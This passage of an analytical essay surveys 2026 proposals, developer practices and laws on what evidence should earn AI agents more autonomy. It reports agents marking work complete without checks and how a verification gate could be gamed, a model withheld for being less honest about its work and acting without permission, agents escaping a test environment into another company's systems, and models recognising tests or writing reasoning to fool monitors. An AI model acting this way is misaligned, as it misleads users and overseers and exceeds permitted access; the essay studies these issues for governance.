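### Evidence gates for coding agents

*Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) goes further and lists the evidence required of programming agents at each level. It describes a system that records what a coding agent does and separates the agent's claims from proof. Marking an item on its to-do list as completed counts only as a claim. Proof is an independent check run after the last edit, such as a test, a run of the changed program or a look at the web page in a browser.

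| Level | What the agent may do | Main evidence required first |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Suggest | Propose code that a person applies | None |
| 1. Assisted edit | Edit files under human approval | A record of which edits took effect, and a report of how often the agent hands back unchecked work |
| 2. Verified edit | Hand back work without approval of each step | Every claim either verified or flagged, unchecked work below a target rate, and no leaked passwords or keys |
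| 3. Multi-agent autonomy | Run several sessions and sub-agents that build on each other | At least 95% of completion claims verified on a reference set of tasks, and every hand-off traced |
| 4. Unattended delivery | Merge and release code within a policy | Signed records of origin, tasks checked against known correct results, and a history that can be replayed |

An agent would earn a level of autonomy for one class of task and lose it automatically if later evidence showed a measure past its limit. For example, it would lose the level if a model upgrade made it hand back more unchecked work than the limit allowed.

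Khan and Kumar K S, who work at Intel, have tested the record-keeping but not the gates. They ran a prototype on 45 working sessions from the first author's computer, recorded between April and October 2026 with the agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor. The agent edited code in 893 exchanges, and an estimated 23% of these ended with no independent check after the last edit (95% interval 17% to 36%). The agent also marked 322 to-do items as completed after making edits for them, but for 186 of these (58%), no check had run between the edit and the claim. So 42% of these claims would have counted as verified, while level 3 requires 95%.

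These figures cover ordinary self-reports about finished work, which most calibration studies don't. An unchecked edit may still be good, and the developer may have tested some of the work by hand, so the figures don't show that 58% of the claims were false. All the sessions came from one developer and one product. The first author also judged whether the software had classified the checks correctly, using samples of 30.

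However, the prototype accepted weak evidence. It detected that a check had run but not whether the code had passed, so a failed test also counted as proof. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks. About 40% were runs of the changed program, and 16% only confirmed that the code would load.

This would make the 95% gate easy to game. An agent could run every program once after editing it, ignore the result, and still have all its claims counted as verified. Khan and Kumar K S plan to record whether each check passed, and to build a set of tasks with tests hidden from the agent. Until they do, a high score would show that the agent habitually checks its work, but would be little indication of how often the work is right. The refund agent could likewise support every "refund completed" with a payment record and still break the returns policy.

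### Certification by simulation

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes certifying an agent before it does any real work. The process starts from an "operational envelope", which lists the agent's permitted actions, its subject area, the safety and legal rules it must follow, and its level of autonomy. Software then generates test scenarios from a structured description of the industry and its regulations. Each rule has at least one scenario in which the agent should apply it and one in which the agent should detect a violation. An AI judge marks the agent's responses.

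An agent that passes at least 95% of the scenarios is approved. One that passes between 80% and 95% needs a senior person's review before use, and one that passes fewer is blocked. The resulting "Trust Certificate" carries a signature tied to the exact code, model and set of rules, so a change to any of them cancels it. Agents with more autonomy would face more scenarios and need a higher pass mark, in line with the Princeton researchers' recommendation that reliability requirements rise with autonomy. But Tuan and Sanyal don't give a separate pass mark for each level of autonomy.

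Their example of why this matters comes from a Vietnamese bank, where an agent screened new customers while people still made the decisions. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank, not the software's supplier, would have been liable. Such a fault could affect every customer whose name has an accent, so an average pass rate describes it poorly.

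The thresholds also have little evidence behind them. Tuan and Sanyal call them illustrative and haven't compared them with incidents in real use. An "approved" agent with a 5% error rate would cost the retailer an average of $15 per large refund, while a review costs $3. Small tests add to the problem, because an agent that passes 90% of scenarios in the long run has an 18% chance of passing at least 95% of a set of 30.

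The paper's experiment tested the scenario generator but did not test the certificate. Three models wrote 5,400 scenarios for banking, insurance, healthcare and financial technology in the United States and Vietnam. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Information given to the generator | Share of 125 legal requirements covered | Share of 25 planted faults caught when run |
|---|---|---|
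| Job title and industry only | 41% | 48% |
| Invented user types and test categories | 33% | 53% |
| Extracts from the industry description | 45% | 57% |
| The full structured description | 48% | 40% |

With all three models, the full description clearly covered more of the legal requirements than the invented user types did. Its advantage over the other two methods could be due to chance, as could the differences in faults caught. The best method covered only about half of the legal requirements, while a valid certificate is supposed to cover 95%. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass mark, and the software that would block uncertified agents has been designed but not built. Tuan founded the company whose platform the paper evaluates and wrote the checklist of legal requirements.

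This scheme relies on self-reported confidence at the second-highest level of autonomy, where the agent acts within its limits and refers a case to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold. The judge assesses legal compliance, accuracy, staying within limits and resistance to manipulation, but not whether the agent's confidence is calibrated or is higher on cases it is more likely to get right.

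### Moving up slowly and down quickly

Other proposals from 2026 focus on how an agent moves between levels. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) grants autonomy separately for each skill, and the agent can't promote itself. Promotion requires evidence of competence at that skill and a recorded decision by a person, but the system demotes the agent automatically when quality drops. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, requires an agent to complete three work cycles at the first tier, five at the second and eight at the third to move up, with errors below a limit and no critical errors. Any team member can demote the agent without permission. The agent also loses a tier if the team no longer has enough people to check its work, even though a busy retailer would be tempted to give it more freedom at that point.

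Counting cycles works less well when some kinds of cases are rare. If a cycle is a month and 50 of the retailer's 1,000 monthly refunds are large, eight cycles cover 7,600 small refunds but only 400 large ones. The retailer should instead count small and large refunds separately.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which concerns agents that repair computer networks, bases promotion partly on how often people override the agent. This rate is easy to measure, but it depends on how carefully people look. Suppose the refund agent gets 5% of refunds wrong. Employees who catch 80% of its errors will override 4% of its proposals. If they grow tired and catch only half, they will override 2.5%, and the agent will appear to have improved. Such a scheme needs some cases with known answers to check whether the reviewers are still paying attention. The paper's rule for demotion is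 better because each category of incident has its own failure limit, so after a run of mistakes in one category, the agent loses its autonomy only in that category.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds two restrictions on what counts as evidence. Skill at analysing a problem doesn't justify permission to act on the analysis, and results from a test environment don't carry over to real work unless someone has defined the conditions under which they should. For the retailer, an agent that explains the returns policy perfectly hasn't shown that it can be trusted with the payment function. The proposal also suggests a waiting period after a demotion, so that an agent near the limit doesn't keep switching between promotion and demotion.

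Slow promotion and fast demotion make sense when a mistaken grant does much more harm than a mistaken refusal, as with refunds. The shared view is that few agents belong at the top of the scale yet. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay within the first three of their five levels, because the upper two have wider scope and potential impact, and so need much stronger justification and safeguards. They would treat an agent that saves code changes, which a person can reverse, very differently from one that sends commands to a chemical plant.

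### What developers require of their own models

Developers make a similar decision when they release a model or give it wider access inside the company. Some have begun to borrow the safety case, long used in industries where failures can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

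OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on September 29, 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, not the use of a finished model.

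Several of the recommendations concern the quality of evidence. Developers should store transcripts of the agent's actions where nobody can alter them afterwards. They should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress, because good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. They also shouldn't show the model's written reasoning to the automated graders that set rewards. Otherwise training could teach the model to write reasoning that earns high scores, and people who monitor that reasoning for misconduct would learn less from it.

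One release decision depended partly on how honestly a model reported its own work. On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It was also more prone to continue tasks without asking for permission, and it sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

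The first fault affects the self-reports that users rely on after leaving an agent to work alone, and the second is what an autonomy certificate is meant to detect. The two are worse together, because a user who isn't told what the agent did can't tell that it exceeded its permission. The model had meanwhile improved at finishing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, so a company that looked only at capability would have released it. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permission without making it give up too easily. The published accounts don't give the failure rates or the pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how strict the standard was.

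OpenAI has also withdrawn and restored access based on evidence. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw failures that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. This resembles the retailer's rule of suspending an agent and retesting the corrected version, except that the same company built the model, wrote the tests and decided whether the model had passed.

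By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that it relies mainly on confinement and monitoring during research, because it can't yet count on a model's good behaviour. Models train without live internet access, and teams of the company's strongest models try to break out of confinement. As a model gains wider access, the company depends more on evidence that the model behaves as intended. An internal safety group may review these decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

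Outside evaluators could make such reviews more credible. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. How much either step helps will depend on whether the outsiders can see the records, publish their findings and delay a release. Evaluators who can only advise would resemble a bank's internal reviewers more than an aviation authority.

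In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, a document describing how the model should behave, Anthropic says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. It links this aim to better ways for people and AI systems to verify each other's claims and share information. The document sets no success rate or number of cases that would qualify Claude for a particular permission.

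Users make their own decisions about autonomy much less formally. In the Anthropic usage study, experienced users of Claude Code chose full automatic approval more often than new ones, and also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when something looked wrong. Their trust may well rest on experience of the agent's work, but that experience is private and unaudited, and people notice some kinds of error more easily than others. The developer in the Soei sessions came back 195 times after more than half an hour away, and each time had to work out what the agent had actually finished.

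### What laws require

The EU AI Act has the most detailed duties on oversight and accuracy. These duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for judging people's creditworthiness. The refund agent would probably fall outside this category, since ordinary customer service isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it, and the developer must help them guard against relying on it too much. The oversight must suit the risk, the setting and the system's level of autonomy. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must state in the instructions. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and probability thresholds that the developer defined beforehand. Article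 12 requires the system to record events automatically.

None of these articles sets a numerical threshold. The developer chooses it and, for most uses on the list, also assesses whether its own system complies. The Act therefore accepts a developer's claims about accuracy, though it requires documents and logs that an authority can inspect later. It doesn't specify how much weight to give a system's own statement of confidence. If human oversight relied on that confidence to decide which cases a person sees, the accuracy and testing duties would arguably cover it, but the text doesn't explicitly require calibration.

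These duties were originally due in August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses on the list, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review. Vietnam has also passed an AI law. Tuan and Sanyal say it classes AI in financial services as high-risk, with compliance due in September 2027. They expect certificates like theirs to help companies comply, and Khan and Kumar K S expect their activity records to do the same for the EU Act. Neither matching of tools to legal requirements is an official interpretation.

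US state laws mostly cover the developers of the most advanced models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices fit this law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The California law comes unusually close to addressing self-report. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and it requires them to report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. But it sets no standard of evidence for letting an agent act alone, and a refund agent that falsely claimed to have checked an order would fall far below the reporting threshold.

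Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. The bill covers how developers of advanced models manage safety, rather than whether a given agent has earned a given permission. An auditor could find that a developer had fully followed its own safety plan even though its agent got 5% of large refunds wrong. A yearly audit would also come too late for an agent whose model changes every few months, unless the auditor examined how the developer tests each new version.

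Two California bills address who should assess AI systems and their developers. As drafted in 2025, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of conduct, including independence from the companies they audit. SB 813 would have the state recognise private bodies that certify AI developers or their models, and an early version gave certified developers a defence against some injury claims. AB 1405 sets no performance level for autonomy, and SB 813 leaves the standards largely to the certifying bodies. Neither bill addresses an AI system's claims about itself. SB 813 comes closer to creating an autonomy certificate, but it carries the same risk as credit ratings, because developers would prefer a lenient certifier.

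In banking, where rules on evidence for automated decisions are oldest, the US guidance on models (SR 26-2) excludes agentic AI altogether.

### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

Under all these schemes, enough evidence could justify a high level of autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face reject this for the highest level. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code without limits that people have set in advance. They examine values such as safety, privacy, security and accuracy, and conclude that the risk to people grows as people give up control. One of their examples is from 1980, when US warning systems falsely reported a large Soviet missile attack and people discovered the error by checking other sensors.

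Mitchell and her colleagues reach a narrower conclusion than their title might suggest. They accept partially autonomous agents, which would include a refund agent confined to one payment function with a daily cap, even if no employee approved its payments. They object to agents whose actions nobody can list beforehand. The retailer's calculations don't work for those agents, because they require a known set of possible errors and the cost of each. The difficulty of testing for very rare failures also supports their position, since an agent that can do anything its code allows has many rare ways to fail. The break-in at Hugging Face supports it too, because OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that was supposed to contain them.

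Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of their highest level of autonomy may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they see two exceptions. One is a closed environment, such as a simulation, where mistakes can't affect the outside world. The other is work so complex that human intervention makes the result worse. The first exception depends on how well the environment is isolated. A developer could test the second by comparing results with and without human involvement.

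Supporters of graduated grants would add that even the top levels keep some limits. A level 4 agent under Soei releases code only within a policy and automatically loses the permission if its results get worse, and Feng and colleagues leave the observer an off-switch. On this view, people use the evidence from each level to decide whether the next is safe, so nobody has to decide in advance where to stop. But success at one level may be weak evidence about the next, just as a good record on small refunds is weak evidence about large ones. A system might also behave well as long as people can easily correct it, then behave badly at a level where they can't.

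Keeping a person in charge also has drawbacks, and safety reviews rarely consider the people they affect. In the earlier example, reviewing every small refund cost the retailer $1,800 a month more than auditing a sample. The retailer can afford the difference, but in other fields waiting could lead to injuries. If Waymo's figures are right, requiring a human driver would increase the number of serious crashes where its cars operate. An approval requirement may also protect people less than it appears to if the reviewer approves actions without looking at them.

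The 1980 alarm helps show when human control is worth requiring. The people who caught the error had other sensors to check the warning against and enough time to do it. An employee who sees only the refund agent's summary has no such advantage, and requiring their approval would add $3 to each refund without stopping many of the wrong ones.
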